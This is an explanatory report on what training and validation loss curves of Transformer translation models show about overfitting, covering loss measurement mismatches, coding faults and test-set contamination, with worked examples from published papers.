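# Training and validation loss curves in Transformer translation models: what they show about overfitting and generalisation

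## What the training and validation curves of a translation model measure

A neural machine translation system learns from a large collection of sentence pairs, each a sentence in one language and its human translation in another. Since 2017, the usual network has been the Transformer. During training, the software logs a loss, a number that is lower the better the network predicts the human translations. Practitioners plot this loss over time for the training pairs (the training curve) and for pairs they kept out of training (the validation curve).

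When the training and validation loss curves stay close together to the end of a run, many people conclude that the model has not overfitted (roughly, fitted its training pairs at the expense of other text) and that it will translate new sentences well. This report examines how much of that conclusion the two curves support and which other measurements are needed to establish the rest.

### One token at a time

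The original Transformer has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes in the source sentence as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers that reflects its context. The decoder produces the translation from left to right. At each position, it uses the encoder's output and the preceding target tokens to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Effective General-Domain Data Inclusion for the Machine Translation Task by Vanilla Transformers* (Soliman, 2022) describes a small German-to-English version that assigns probabilities to 56,225 English tokens at each position.

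Many translation systems are now large language models, which are first trained on huge amounts of general text and usually have no separate encoder. In *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, Stap (2025) recalls going from training 93-million-parameter models from scratch to fine-tuning 65-billion-parameter models during a single doctorate. The token-by-token loss has the same form in both cases.

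During training, the decoder receives the human translation, shifted by one position, with a mask that hides later tokens. It therefore predicts the fifth token from the correct first four, even if it would have got the second one wrong. This is called teacher forcing. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model trained only on correct prefixes can compound small errors when it has to generate a whole sentence on its own. The validation loss normally uses teacher forcing too, so both curves measure how well the model continues a correct translation rather than one it generated itself.

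### Cross-entropy and perplexity

The loss is the cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the reference translation:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the source sentence, yₜ is the reference token at position t, and the sum runs over all N target tokens in the data. With natural logarithms, L is measured in nats, and perplexity is e to the power L. A perplexity of 10 means that the average loss is the same as if the model had given every reference token a probability of 1/10.

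Take the German sentence "Die Katze schläft" with the reference "The cat sleeps". The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Reference token | Probability from the model | Negative log (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| cat | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| sleeps | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| end of sentence | 0.9 | 0.11 |

The last column adds up to 2.04, which over four tokens gives a loss of 0.51 nats per token and a perplexity of 1.67. More than half of the total comes from "sleeps", but this may not be a fault in the model, because "The cat is sleeping" is just as good a translation. If 30% of human translators write "sleeps" here and 70% write "is", a model that assigns probabilities of exactly 0.3 and 0.7 matches them perfectly. Its loss is still 1.20 nats when the reference has "sleeps" and 0.36 when it has "is", which averages 0.61. A worse model that splits its probability evenly between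 the two words has a loss of 0.69.

The 0.61 nats are the entropy of the human choice, and the extra 0.08 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities lie from the human ones. The same split holds in general. If p stands for the distribution of human translations and q for the model's, then

expected cross-entropy = entropy of p + divergence of q from p

The divergence between the model's distribution and that of human translators is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. A good model's loss on new text therefore approaches the entropy of human translation, not zero. Nobody knows that entropy, because only samples of human translation are available. A validation loss of 1.5 nats could be 1.4 nats of legitimate variety and 0.1 of model error, or the reverse, and the curve would look the same.

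For *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it* (2020), Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues trained 40 Transformers on European Parliament proceedings, translating 20 languages into and out of English. Into English, the cross-entropy on test sentences averaged 57.3 bits per sentence (bits are the unit when the logarithm has base 2), ranging from 48.1 for Romanian to 67.7 for Dutch. Without the source sentence, a decoder's cross-entropy on the same English text was 154.2 bits per sentence, so the source sentence removed about 63% of the uncertainty on average. The remaining 57 bits reflect both the variety in human translations and the models' shortcomings, so they are only an upper limit on that variety.

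The lowest possible loss is different for training pairs. If a source sentence occurs only once in the training data, with one reference, a network large enough to store the pair can bring its loss on that pair close to zero, unless something like label smoothing (training towards a softened target) keeps the loss higher. A model that has stored "sleeps" for this particular sentence about the cat gets a lower training loss than a model that predicts the true probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. If its certainty carries over to similar sentences, its loss on new text will be higher.

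### The data split and the textbook shapes

Practitioners divide their sentence pairs into three sets. They use the training set to update the model's weights, and the validation set to compare checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and decide when to stop. The test set should stay unused until those choices are made, because picking the checkpoint with the best validation score makes that score slightly overstate the model's performance. For instance, Roy, Rahaman and colleagues (2025) divided 14,667 Bangla–English pairs into 11,733 for training and 1,467 each for validation and testing in *Advancing Bangla Machine Translation Through Informal Datasets*.

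The textbook chapter *Generalization*, from *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that the training loss is a biased estimate of the loss on new data because the training examples shaped the weights. Scoring a fixed model on examples that had no influence on it is ordinary estimation of an average. Both points assume that the new data come from the same distribution as the old. Without that assumption, or some substitute for it, nothing follows about generalisation, according to the chapter.

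The loss gap is a checkpoint's validation loss minus its training loss, with both computed in the same way. Published plots often instead show a training loss logged while the weights were still changing and with dropout (the random switching-off of parts of the network) turned on.

Machine Learning Mastery's *How to use Learning Curves to Diagnose Machine Learning Model Performance* describes the popular scheme for reading the curves. If a model is underfitted, its training loss stays high or is still falling when training ends. If it is overfitted, its training loss keeps falling while its validation loss starts to rise. With a good fit, both curves level off "with a minimal gap between the two final loss values". A Machine Learning Mastery tutorial on plotting the curves of a Transformer translator refers readers to this scheme for diagnosis.

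*MiniGPT* (2026) reports overfitting in a small language model. Between steps 1,750 and 5,000, the training loss fell from 1.099 to 0.611 while the validation loss rose from 1.478 to 1.706, widening the gap from 0.38 to 1.10. Even at step 5,000, the validation loss was slightly below the 1.724 that a smaller baseline model reached after 3,000 steps. Overfitting is a trend within a run, so an overfitted model can still have a lower loss than another model on held-out text.

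An underfitted model can also have the "minimal gap" that the scheme treats as a sign of a good fit. Dive into Deep Learning describes underfitting as substantial training and validation errors with little gap between them. Only the height of the curves distinguishes the two cases, and because the entropy is unknown, there is no absolute value to compare the losses with.

The word "overfitting" also has two meanings. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* uses it for a large gap between training and validation loss, whereas Machine Learning Mastery uses it for a rising validation loss. A model whose training loss falls quickly while its validation loss falls slowly is overfitted under the first definition but still improving under the second. The book notes that overfitting in its sense is "not always a bad thing", since the best deep networks often do far better on training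 data than on held-out data. The narrower sense is more useful in practice. In that sense, a model overfits when more training or more parameters improve its fit to the training data but worsen a named held-out measure.

### A small gap, a steady validation loss, a good translation

People who read two close curves as good news are usually claiming that the gap is small, that the validation loss has not begun to rise, and that the model translates new text well. The first two claims can be true when the third is false. For example, a network that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has a loss of 10.37 nats per token on both the training and the validation data. The gap is zero and the validation loss has not risen, but the output is random tokens.

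*Vectorizing Classical Tamil* (2026) describes an encoder-decoder that writes commentary on classical verses. Its held-out loss was lowest after four epochs, and its developers went back to that checkpoint. This was the right decision because the loss rose afterwards, but the model was still poor at predicting held-out text. Its lowest loss was 9.42, which is a perplexity of about 12,000 if the loss is in nats, as is usual.

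Translation quality is judged on the text the model generates on its own. BLEU, long the most common automatic score, calculates the proportion of word sequences in the output that also occur in a reference translation, separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words. It then takes the geometric mean of the four proportions and penalises output that is too short. Scores run from 0 to 100, though some papers report them from 0 to 1. As Bugliarello and colleagues stress, BLEU scores are comparable only within one target language and one way of splitting text into words. BLEU also gives low scores to paraphrases. The output "The cat is sleeping" shares no three-word sequence with the reference "The cat sleeps", so its score is zero under BLEU in its plain form.

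Learned quality metrics such as COMET and BLEURT are neural networks trained to predict human judgements, and they can give credit for a paraphrase. The choice of metric affects how serious a problem looks. *TopXGen* (2025) tracked BLEU and the learned metric MetricX while a translation model was trained further on machine-generated sentence pairs. For languages where the generator was the weaker translator, quality declined more sharply in BLEU than in MetricX.

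### How published papers read their curves

*Enhancing Language Learning through Technology* (Nourmohammadi Khiarak, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 71-million-parameter Transformer trained to translate English into Azerbaijani in Arabic script. After 60 epochs, the training loss was about 2.33 and the validation loss 2.34. From these losses the paper concludes both that the system was "not overfitting" and that it had "good generalization ability" on new text. The gap is small, but the loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 10, and the test scores are low. On a scale from 0 to 1, GLEU, a relative of BLEU, was 0.015 on the paper's own test set and 0.008 on United Nations text.

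GLEU may be a poor measure here, because GPT-4 scored only 0.010 on both sets. The target script's current spelling rules date from 2020, and a word spelled differently from the reference adds nothing to the GLEU score. ChrF compares sequences of characters, so small spelling differences lower it less. On the United Nations text, GPT-4 had a chrF score of 0.399 and the new model 0.166, which is evidence against the new model generalising well, at least to that kind of text.

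Roy and colleagues compared an older recurrent network with several pretrained Transformers on informal Bangla. The recurrent network's validation loss stayed flat or rose slightly after five epochs, which they interpreted as "immediate over-fitting". But its test BLEU was 1.07 and its output included strings like "the the the the", so the evidence fits a model that never learned the task about as well as one that overfitted. They credited the Transformers with "good convergence profiles", although test BLEU ranged from 11.69 for the smallest to 56.83 for the largest. The top scores may be generous, since the paper also describes picking, out of five candidate translations, the one closest to the reference, but the models still differed greatly in quality.

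Some papers report only a training curve. *Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation Using Recurrent Neural Networks and Transfer Learning* (2025) interprets a steadily falling training loss on English–Igbo as a sign that the model "had not fully converged". That may be correct, but training loss can also keep falling while a model overfits. The training losses of *MiniGPT* and the Tamil model kept falling long after their held-out losses had started to rise.

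*Implementation of Machine Translation for the Uzbek Language Based on Transformer Models* (2026) likewise plots only the training loss, but it also reports the fine-tuned model's BLEU scores, which are 0.29 on the training set, 0.27 on the validation set and 0.22 on the test set. Google Translate, which was not fine-tuned on this data, scored 0.37 on the same training set and 0.34 on the test set. So perhaps 0.03 of the fine-tuned model's 0.07 drop comes from a harder test set rather than overfitting.

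Soliman's use of the curves is better supported, because it compares two models and checks the result on translations. One model trained on about 175,000 sentence pairs of news commentary from the WMT'13 translation workshop. The other trained on the same data plus 194,000 pairs from TED talks (IWSLT'16), which Soliman expected to reduce overfitting to the news data. By epoch 20 the training losses were nearly equal, but the model with more data had a validation loss about 0.5 lower, which corresponds to roughly 40% lower perplexity. Its BLEU score on the news test set was 23.1, compared with 21.2 for the model trained only on news.

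## Making the two curves comparable

Soliman compared one model's validation loss with another's, so any quirk in the loss calculation affected both alike. Comparing a single model's training and validation curves is harder, because the two usually show different quantities. The software records training loss while updating the weights, but calculates validation loss in a separate pass with a fixed checkpoint. These differences can shift the curves by more than a nat relative to each other, making the gap look too small or too large.

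Below, the "apparent gap" is the validation loss minus the logged training loss. The "loss gap" is the validation loss minus the re-evaluated training loss. The re-evaluated training loss is the same checkpoint's loss on a sample of training pairs, scored exactly like the validation pairs.

### Dropout

Dropout sets a random fraction p of a layer's outputs to zero at every training step. As *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, standard implementations multiply the remaining outputs by 1/(1 − p) to keep the overall scale the same on average, and do nothing at evaluation time. With p = 0.1, the remaining outputs grow by about 11%. Even with this rescaling, training loss is usually higher than the full network would give, because some outputs are missing, while validation loss is measured on the full network. Dropout therefore makes the gap between validation and training loss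 look too small, and often negative.

*Deep Learning* (2018) compares two training runs of an image classifier. Without dropout, the training error kept falling after the validation error had begun to level off. With dropout, the validation error lay below the training error instead of above it, mainly because the training errors were much larger. The validation errors were of similar size in both runs.

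Part of that rise in training error is real, since a network trained with dropout also fits its training data less closely. Scoring the training data again with dropout off shows how much of the rise is only noise. *Study of Dropout in PointPillars with 3D Object Detection* (2024) did this for an object detector. The loss without dropout was close to the logged training loss, but the difference grew as the dropout rate rose.

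The same thing happens in models that generate text. Lightrun's *facebookresearch parlai suspecious bug* reproduces a report from a user of ParlAI, a dialogue toolkit, whose validation loss was always below the training loss on two datasets. The user suspected the validation code because it supplied the reference tokens when calculating the loss, but this is teacher forcing, which training also uses. When the user set dropout to zero, the two losses became roughly equal. Removing teacher forcing from validation alone would have created the opposite mismatch. A forum question, *Compute the validation/testing loss of seq2seq*, describes this result, in which the validation loss is far above the training loss and does not fall.

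Models trained with dropout commonly have lower perplexity on validation data than on training data. *Neural Machine Translating from Natural Language to SPARQL* (2019) reports this as "an unusual phenomenon" in a Transformer that translates questions into database queries.

Translation toolkits can make training harder in other ways. Marian (*Fast Neural Machine Translation in C++*), for example, has options to drop whole source words and to put every nth line into capitals as it forms batches. If these changes are applied only to the training data, they too will usually raise the logged training loss.

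### The half-epoch lag

According to its documentation, the deep-learning library Keras displays the training loss as an average over all batches in the current epoch (one pass through the training data), but computes the validation loss using the model at the end of the epoch. If the loss falls steadily during the epoch, the average equals the value halfway through, so the training curve lags by half an epoch. While the model is improving, this lag makes the gap between training and validation loss look too small. *Physics-based Deep Learning* (2021) uses the lag to explain why the validation loss is below the training loss in one of its examples.

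A PyImageSearch tutorial recommends moving the training curve half an epoch to the left. In its example, an image classifier has a training loss of 0.543 and a validation loss of 0.328 after the first epoch, and a training loss of 0.340 after the second. The midpoint of the two training losses, 0.442, is an estimate of the training loss at the end of the first epoch. Using it removes about half of the difference between training and validation loss. The rest may come from dropout or similar methods, and from the loss falling faster at the start than a straight line would. By epoch 24, the same shift changes the training loss by only 0.002. The lag matters most at the steep beginning of a run and has little effect on where two flat curves end.

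Epochs can be long in translation, but the software may average the training loss over a shorter period. Marian prints its progress every 1,000 updates by default. If the printed loss is the average since the previous printout, it lags behind the current model by about 500 updates, however large the training set is.

Lag and dropout probably also explain a result from solar physics. In *Transformers for Stratified Spectropolarimetric Inversion*, Campbell, Mathioudakis and Quintero Noda (2025) trained a Transformer to infer temperature, gas velocity and magnetic field in the Sun's atmosphere from polarised light. Its validation loss (mean squared error) was consistently slightly below its training loss. They attributed the gap to averaging the training loss over small batches, which adds random variation and can raise the reported value, whereas they calculated the validation loss over the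 whole validation set at once.

Averaging over batches cannot by itself produce a consistent difference between the training and validation losses. With fixed weights and equal batches, the average of the batch losses equals the loss on all the examples, and random variation would lower the training loss as often as raise it. A consistent difference can arise because the weights improve between batches and because dropout is on when the training loss is measured. The Transformer had a dropout rate of 0.1 in its feed-forward layers, which the explanation does not mention. The weights improve less between batches as the curves flatten, so dropout is the more likely cause late in the run. Campbell and colleagues concluded from the curves that the model had not overfitted. They may be right, and they also tested it on a separate snapshot of the simulated Sun. But without dropout the training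 loss would probably have been lower than the one they plotted, perhaps lower than the validation loss.

### Label smoothing

With ordinary cross-entropy, the training target gives the reference token a probability of 1 and every other token 0. Label smoothing softens this target. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, write the new target for token k as

y′ₖ = (1 − α) yₖ + α/K

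Here yₖ is the original target (1 or 0), α is the amount of smoothing and K is the size of the vocabulary. If qₖ is the model's probability for token k, the loss at one position becomes

smoothed loss = (1 − α) × (−ln q of the reference token) + α × (average of −ln qₖ over the vocabulary)

The first bracket is the plain loss. The second penalises the model for giving any token a tiny probability.

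The smoothed loss cannot fall to zero, because its lowest possible value is the entropy of the softened target. With α = 0.1 and K = 32,000, the reference token has a target of 0.900003 and each of the other 31,999 tokens has 0.000003125:

- The reference token contributes −0.900003 × ln 0.900003 = 0.095 nats.
- The other tokens together contribute −31,999 × 0.000003125 × ln 0.000003125 = 1.268 nats.

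The floor is therefore about 1.36 nats. A model that reaches it gives the reference token a probability of 0.9, which corresponds to a plain loss of 0.105. If the model becomes more certain than that, its plain loss keeps falling towards zero but its smoothed loss rises.

If the training curve shows the smoothed loss and the validation curve shows the plain loss, the training curve is too high and the gap looks too small, by an amount that grows during training. Both losses are 10.37 nats for a model that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary, but they differ by 1.26 nats when the smoothed loss is at its lowest possible value.

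Lightrun's *Is my training routine normal?* reproduces a log from the first 50 updates of a translation Transformer, in which the smoothed loss is 15.519 and the plain loss, labelled "nll_loss", is 15.428. They are still almost equal because the model has learned very little. Both losses are in bits, since the log gives a perplexity of 44,083, which is 2 to the power 15.428. In nats, the plain loss is 10.69. Plotting one curve in bits and the other in nats would make the curve in bits 44% too high.

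Some software subtracts the floor. Joey NMT's *Source code for joeynmt.loss* calculates the divergence from the softened target instead of the cross-entropy, so the minimum is zero. Lightrun's *tunz transformer pytorch normalized crossed entropy and label smoothing* quotes code that subtracts a constant for readability, which its programmer copied from the Tensor2Tensor toolkit. With the floor subtracted, the evenly spread model has a smoothed loss of 9.01 and a plain loss of 10.37. A training curve calculated this way is usually too low to compare with a plain validation loss, and makes the gap between them look too large.

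Smoothing also changes the model itself, but by much less. Müller and colleagues list English–German results in which a Transformer had a perplexity of 4.92 with smoothing and 4.67 without it, a difference of 0.05 nats in plain loss. Its BLEU score was slightly better with smoothing.

### Totals, averages and padding

*The Quantum Shortcut* (Nebli, Keibel and colleagues, 2026) compares four language models but leaves one out of its plot of training losses, because that model's training code logged the total loss of each sequence instead of the average per token. The sequences were 1,024 tokens long, so the total was about 1,024 times the average. The validation losses were unaffected because one shared program calculated them for all four models.

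An error of that size is obvious on a plot, but others are not. In an invented example, a batch contains two reference translations, one with 10 tokens at a loss of 3 nats each and the other with 40 tokens at 1.75 nats each. To fit both into a rectangular array, the software adds 30 dummy tokens, called padding, to the shorter one.

| How the software combines the losses | Result (nats) |
|---|---|
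| Total over all tokens | 100 |
| Average total per sentence | 50 |
| Average of the two sentences' per-token losses | 2.38 |
| Average over the 50 real tokens | 2.00 |
| Average over all 80 positions, with padding at zero loss | 1.25 |

The last three results all look like ordinary losses per token. In the 2.38, the short sentence counts as much as the long one. The 1.25 is too low because padding lowers the average, and more padding would lower it further.

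Whether the gap between the curves looks too large or too small depends on which curve is wrong. During training, Marian by default collects 100 batches at a time and sorts the sentences by target length, which leaves little padding. If a toolkit that counted padding when averaging the loss sorted this way for training but not for validation, its validation loss would be too low and the gap would look too small. Joey NMT excludes padding and returns a total loss, so the result depends on what the rest of the program divides that total by.

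### Averaged weights

Some toolkits keep a running average of the weights. In NVIDIA's *Callbacks*, the rule after each update is

new average = decay × old average + (1 − decay) × current weights

An exponential moving average of the weights with a decay of 0.999 mostly reflects the last few thousand updates. Averaging cancels some of the random movement between updates, and the averaged model often has a lower loss than the current one. When this option is on, Marian uses the averaged weights for validation and for the saved model. It still computes the logged training loss from the current weights, so the gap between training and validation loss looks too small. Early in a run the gap can look too large instead, because the average still contains older, worse weights.

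Training loss can exceed validation loss even without dropout. In *Loss, MAE, RMSE of energy from training is higher than those of validation*, an online discussion of a model that predicts atomic energies and forces, turbosonics described a training loss for energy that stayed above the validation loss under several settings, apparently with no dropout. The reply said averaged weights were the likely cause. ATOMMIC's *Callbacks* documents a setting for validating the original weights instead.

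### Easier or harder validation data

Even if the software scores both sets of sentences in the same way, one set may be easier to translate. PyImageSearch lists an easier validation set, together with training examples that have leaked into it, among its three main reasons for a validation loss below the training loss. An easier validation set makes the gap between the two losses too small, and a harder one makes it too large. Default settings can introduce such a difference. For example, Marian leaves out training pairs with sentences longer than 50 tokens, but it accepts validation sentences of up to 1,000 tokens and crops anything longer. The validation set can therefore contain sentences longer than any used in training.

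A reference model that has trained on neither sample can help estimate how much the two differ in difficulty. If its loss is 2.75 nats on the training sample and 2.60 on the validation data, the validation data are about 0.15 nats easier, and the main model's loss gap understates the effect of having trained on the sample by about that much. The Google Translate scores in the Uzbek paper can serve the same purpose, with BLEU in place of the loss.

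A good reference model has the same architecture and vocabulary as the main model and is trained on a separate random slice of the same corpus. It learns the corpus's style as well as the main model does but has not trained on the sampled sentences. Subtracting its difference in loss between the two samples from the main model's difference leaves roughly the effect of training on those sentences. Other models are less suitable because a large public model may have trained on one of the samples, and a model trained on news will have lower loss on news than on other text.

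It may be simpler to set aside a random slice of the training corpus before training and use it as a second validation set. Apart from chance differences, this slice is as difficult as the training data, as long as the training set contains no near-copies of its sentences.

### Re-evaluating the training loss

The following procedure removes the mismatches in scoring and then estimates the difference in difficulty:

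1. Save a checkpoint and use that one file for everything. Choose either the current or the averaged weights.
2. Draw a random sample of training pairs, roughly as many as there are validation pairs, and keep it for the whole run. Apply the same length limits to both sets, and turn off any random changes to the text.
3. Put the model in evaluation mode, which switches off dropout. In PyTorch, the command is model.eval().
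4. Score both sets with teacher forcing and the plain loss. Add up −ln q over all the real target tokens, leave out padding, and divide once at the end by the number of real tokens.
5. Score both sets with the reference model and subtract the difference it finds.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for several checkpoints, and plot these training losses beside the validation losses.

If the two curves still look odd, a further check is to score one checkpoint on both sets in both training and evaluation mode. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, did this with a model that predicts what happens next in a simple simulated environment. In three of four runs, the validation loss had swung up and down for ten epochs without improving, although the training loss was flat or falling. One checkpoint gave these losses:

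| | Training mode | Evaluation mode |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.0149 | 4.5525 |
| Held-out data | 0.0151 | 4.6034 |

Changing the data made almost no difference, but switching from training to evaluation mode multiplied the loss by about 300, so the apparent gap was a measurement error. The cause was batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using the current batch during training but stored averages during evaluation, and the stored averages were out of date. This fault is unlikely in a translation model because the original Transformer uses layer normalisation, which works the same way in both modes. In a model with dropout, the same test would normally give higher losses in training mode.

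The error also affected which checkpoint Singh's training program saved as the best. The program chose the one with the lowest validation loss, but that loss mainly reflected how up to date the stored averages were.

In a translation model, the usual mistake is to overlook a gap between training and validation loss. Suppose a small model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and label smoothing of 0.1, and both logged curves level off at 2.40 nats, which looks like a good fit (all numbers here are invented). The training value is a smoothed loss with dropout on, averaged over the last epoch, while the validation value is the plain loss of the final checkpoint. If the average of −ln qₖ over the vocabulary is 12.0 nats, smoothing contributes 0.1 × 12.0 = 1.20 nats to the training value. The training loss without smoothing is then (2.40 − 1.20)/0.9 = 1.33 nats, which is 1.07 nats below the validation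 loss.

| What the training value measures | Training loss | Validation loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged value | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0.00 |
| Plain loss instead of smoothed | 1.33 | 2.40 | 1.07 |
| Also the final checkpoint instead of an epoch average | 1.30 | 2.40 | 1.10 |
| Also dropout off | 1.14 | 2.40 | 1.26 |

A single re-evaluation gives the last row directly. A gap of 1.26 nats means the model typically assigns a reference token about 3.5 times as much probability in its training pairs as in the validation pairs. If the reference model's loss is 0.15 nats lower on the validation data than on the training data, as in the earlier example, the corrected gap is 1.41 nats.

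## Ruling out coding errors and overlap between training and validation data

Computing training and validation losses in the same way cannot reveal a fault that affects both. The losses can still be close if a program trains and validates the model on the wrong task, or if the validation set repeats text from the training set.

### A program that trained on the wrong target

In *Transformer Training*, a PyTorch forum thread, a user was debugging a translation Transformer written from scratch, with 1,000 training sentences and 200 validation sentences. The training and validation losses followed the same pattern over 20 epochs. One respondent called this a good sign, but the user had expected the validation loss to eventually rise and found the match strange.

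The posted code has two faults, both of which occur in the training and validation loops. One line assigns the source sentence to the target variable, so the model never receives the human translation. At best, the model learns to repeat its input, and the validation loss measures how well it repeats new sentences.

The code also passes identical tokens to the decoder as input and to the loss as labels. In the correct arrangement, which *8.8 Encoder-Decoder Transformer* lays out, the decoder input begins with a start marker and runs one position behind the labels. For the reference "The cat sleeps", the difference looks like this:

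| Position | Correct decoder input | Input without the shift | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | The | The |
| 2 | The | cat | cat |
| 3 | cat | sleeps | sleeps |
| 4 | sleeps | end marker | end marker |

The mask in the code lets each position use its own token and all earlier ones. This is correct for the shifted input, where position 2 holds "The" and the model has to predict "cat". Without the shift, position 2 already holds "cat", and the decoder can copy the answer without using the source. This fault, called target leakage, can make both losses approach zero together, because copying works about as well on validation sentences as on training sentences.

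The mistake is easy to make because the model code may not shift the target tokens. In *The Annotated Transformer*, a widely used teaching implementation, the decoder takes whatever target tokens the calling program supplies. Andrej Karpathy's *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) lists this kind of off-by-one error among the faults that produce no error message.

A model trained with leaked targets fails when it has to translate, because it no longer has a reference to copy. In another forum thread, *Help Needed*, a user describes a Transformer whose loss kept falling although its output only repeated the last token it received. An unshifted target would cause this, but other faults might too.

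The snippet in the first thread also lacks the commands that calculate gradients and update the weights, though comments mark where they belong. The user may have cut the commands before posting. If not, the weights kept their random starting values, and an untrained model has about the same loss on any two similar sets of sentences.

Later in the thread, the person who had replied pointed out that the training loss was stuck, and expected the validation loss to diverge only if the model could bring the training loss down towards zero. The stuck training loss is the more useful clue, because with leakage and working updates both losses should eventually fall almost to zero. A plateau therefore suggests that the updates were missing or too few. With batches of 64 sentences, 20 epochs amount to only 320 updates. The thread never settles the cause, and one case cannot show how common such faults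 are.

Faults in larger training programs can be just as hard to see. In an example from *TTrace* (2025), with training spread over several processors, the loss of a faulty run took 4,000 iterations, more than six hours, to differ by 3% from that of a correct run. In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked how three software frameworks train five large language models and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. As they point out, a falling loss shows that a model is fitting the tokens it receives, which may be the wrong ones.

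### Sentences on both sides of the split

Overlap can bring the curves closer even when the program is correct. Suppose a fraction w of the validation tokens comes from sentences that also occur in the training data, and the model's loss on them equals its training loss. Then

measured gap = (1 − w) × gap on clean sentences

In the invented example from the previous section, the re-evaluated training loss was 1.14 nats and the validation loss was 2.40. If 2.40 is the loss on clean sentences and w, the overlapping share of the validation data, is 0.3, the measured validation loss is 0.7 × 2.40 + 0.3 × 1.14 = 2.02, and the gap shrinks from 1.26 to 0.88. The overlap would therefore have to be extensive for the curves to coincide.

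Overlap between training and validation data can hide the start of overfitting. Suppose overlapping sentences make up 30% of the validation set. If further training raises the loss on clean sentences by 0.10 nats and lowers it on the overlapping ones by 0.30, the measured validation loss falls by 0.02.

Removing exact duplicates leaves many near-duplicates behind. *Lite Training Strategies for Portuguese-English and English-Portuguese Translation* (2020) used 128,000 test pairs drawn at random from ParaCrawl, a deduplicated collection of 20 million sentence pairs from the web. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, 28,913 of the test pairs (23%) scored above 0.7 against a training sentence, and the researchers discarded them.

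A few near-duplicates can noticeably raise a test score. *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026) describes a translation system for an Amazonian language with few written sources. One of its test sets has no sentence identical to one in the training data, but 23 of its 371 reference translations share a run of eight words or tokens with the training data, because the same traditional stories appear in two of the sources. The system scored 64.5 on the whole test set, 80.5 on those 23 sentences and 62.1 on the rest.

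Splitting a corpus at random by sentence also puts neighbouring sentences from the same document on both sides of the split, and these share names, terms and set phrases. Toutou, Harb and Basta (2026), in *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation*, examined a model that translates Egyptian hieroglyphs into German. Its published score was 61.5 BLEU, but they measured 37.0. The 50 test sentences came from 33 documents, all of which had also supplied training sentences. Apart from case and punctuation, 16 of the 50 German test references were identical to training references, as were 23 of the 75 validation references.

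Across five models, BLEU was between 60 and 84 on those 16 sentences and between 31 and 39 on the other 34. Leakage may not explain the whole difference, since 13 of the 16 are short medical instructions such as "Werde getrunken" ("be drunk"), which are probably easier to translate anyway.

Multi-parallel corpora, which contain the same sentences in many languages, create overlap that a search for duplicate pairs misses. If "The cat sleeps" is the reference for a German sentence in training and for a French one in validation, the pairs differ but share a reference. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, tested this with FLORES-200, a test set in about 200 languages. They fine-tuned a Llama model on its sentences, pairing English with ten other languages in both directions, until the model had memorised much of the text. BLEU then rose for most pairs of languages that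 the model had not trained on together, by up to 16 points. COMET fell for most pairs, so the rise in BLEU came from remembered wording rather than better translation.

### Test sets inside pretraining data

Someone who fine-tunes a large language model for translation usually cannot see all the text the model was pretrained on. If the pretraining data contain the validation sentences, the validation loss may be low before fine-tuning begins. A public test set may also seem to confirm the good result if the model has trained on that too.

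Researchers have repeatedly found test data in training corpora. *Prompting PaLM for Translation* (2022) reports substantial overlap between the training data of PaLM, a Google language model, and older test sets from the WMT translation workshop, but much less with newer ones. *Data Portraits* (2023) reports that the Pile, a public pretraining corpus, contains a full document from the WMT 2020 English–Inuktitut test set. Neither finding shows how much the overlap changes a score.

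Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect by adding test sentences to pretraining data on purpose. They first searched their data for WMT 2023 and FLORES test examples and removed from the test sets those that were already there, about 10%. They then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens, of which 5% were translations. From saved checkpoints of these clean models, they started further runs in which test examples replaced a little of the data. The runs covered 42 conditions for each model size, which differed in three ways:

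- The examples contained the source, the reference, or both together.
- They appeared early, midway, late, or spread through training.
- Each appeared 1, 10 or 100 times.

When Kocyigit and colleagues added WMT 2023 test examples to the training data with both source and reference, BLEU on that test set rose by up to 30 points in the larger model and about 9 in the smaller one. To check whether the models had become better at translation in general, they also tested them on WMT 2024, which they had not added. The average gain was up to 26 points larger on the contaminated test set than on the clean one, so most of it did not come from better translation.

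The effect of contamination also depended on when the contaminated examples appeared in training. In one German–English run with 100 copies, a spike of about 70 BLEU points shrank to about 40 points over roughly 100,000 steps. Examples spread evenly through training had the largest lasting effect. For three languages with almost no other text in the training data, contamination had no measurable effect by the end of training. All runs used the same data order, and runs of the same model size started from the same weights, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any single language pair.

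Adding only sources or only references had small and inconsistent effects. This does not necessarily contradict Tan and colleagues, who attribute the inflated scores to memorised references. Their model had learned each reference together with a source sentence of the same meaning, whereas Kocyigit and colleagues added references without any source. Tan and colleagues also trained until memorisation was severe.

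Tests for contamination that examine only the finished model can disagree, so a negative result from one of them is weak evidence that a test set is clean. According to *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), earlier methods based on exact wording flagged all seven models tested as contaminated with FLORES, while a method called STAMP flagged 1.2% of model-language combinations.

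### The checks, in order

Coding checks come first, because a fault in the program makes every later comparison of losses meaningless.

**Overfitting a tiny batch**, by training repeatedly on a few sentence pairs, can reveal coding errors. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* suggests using as few as two. The plain loss should fall to nearly zero, as a reply in *Loss of single batch optimization* also advises, unless the batch contains one source with two different references. If the loss stays high, the labels, the learning rate or the update step is probably wrong. The forum program would fail this test if run exactly as posted.

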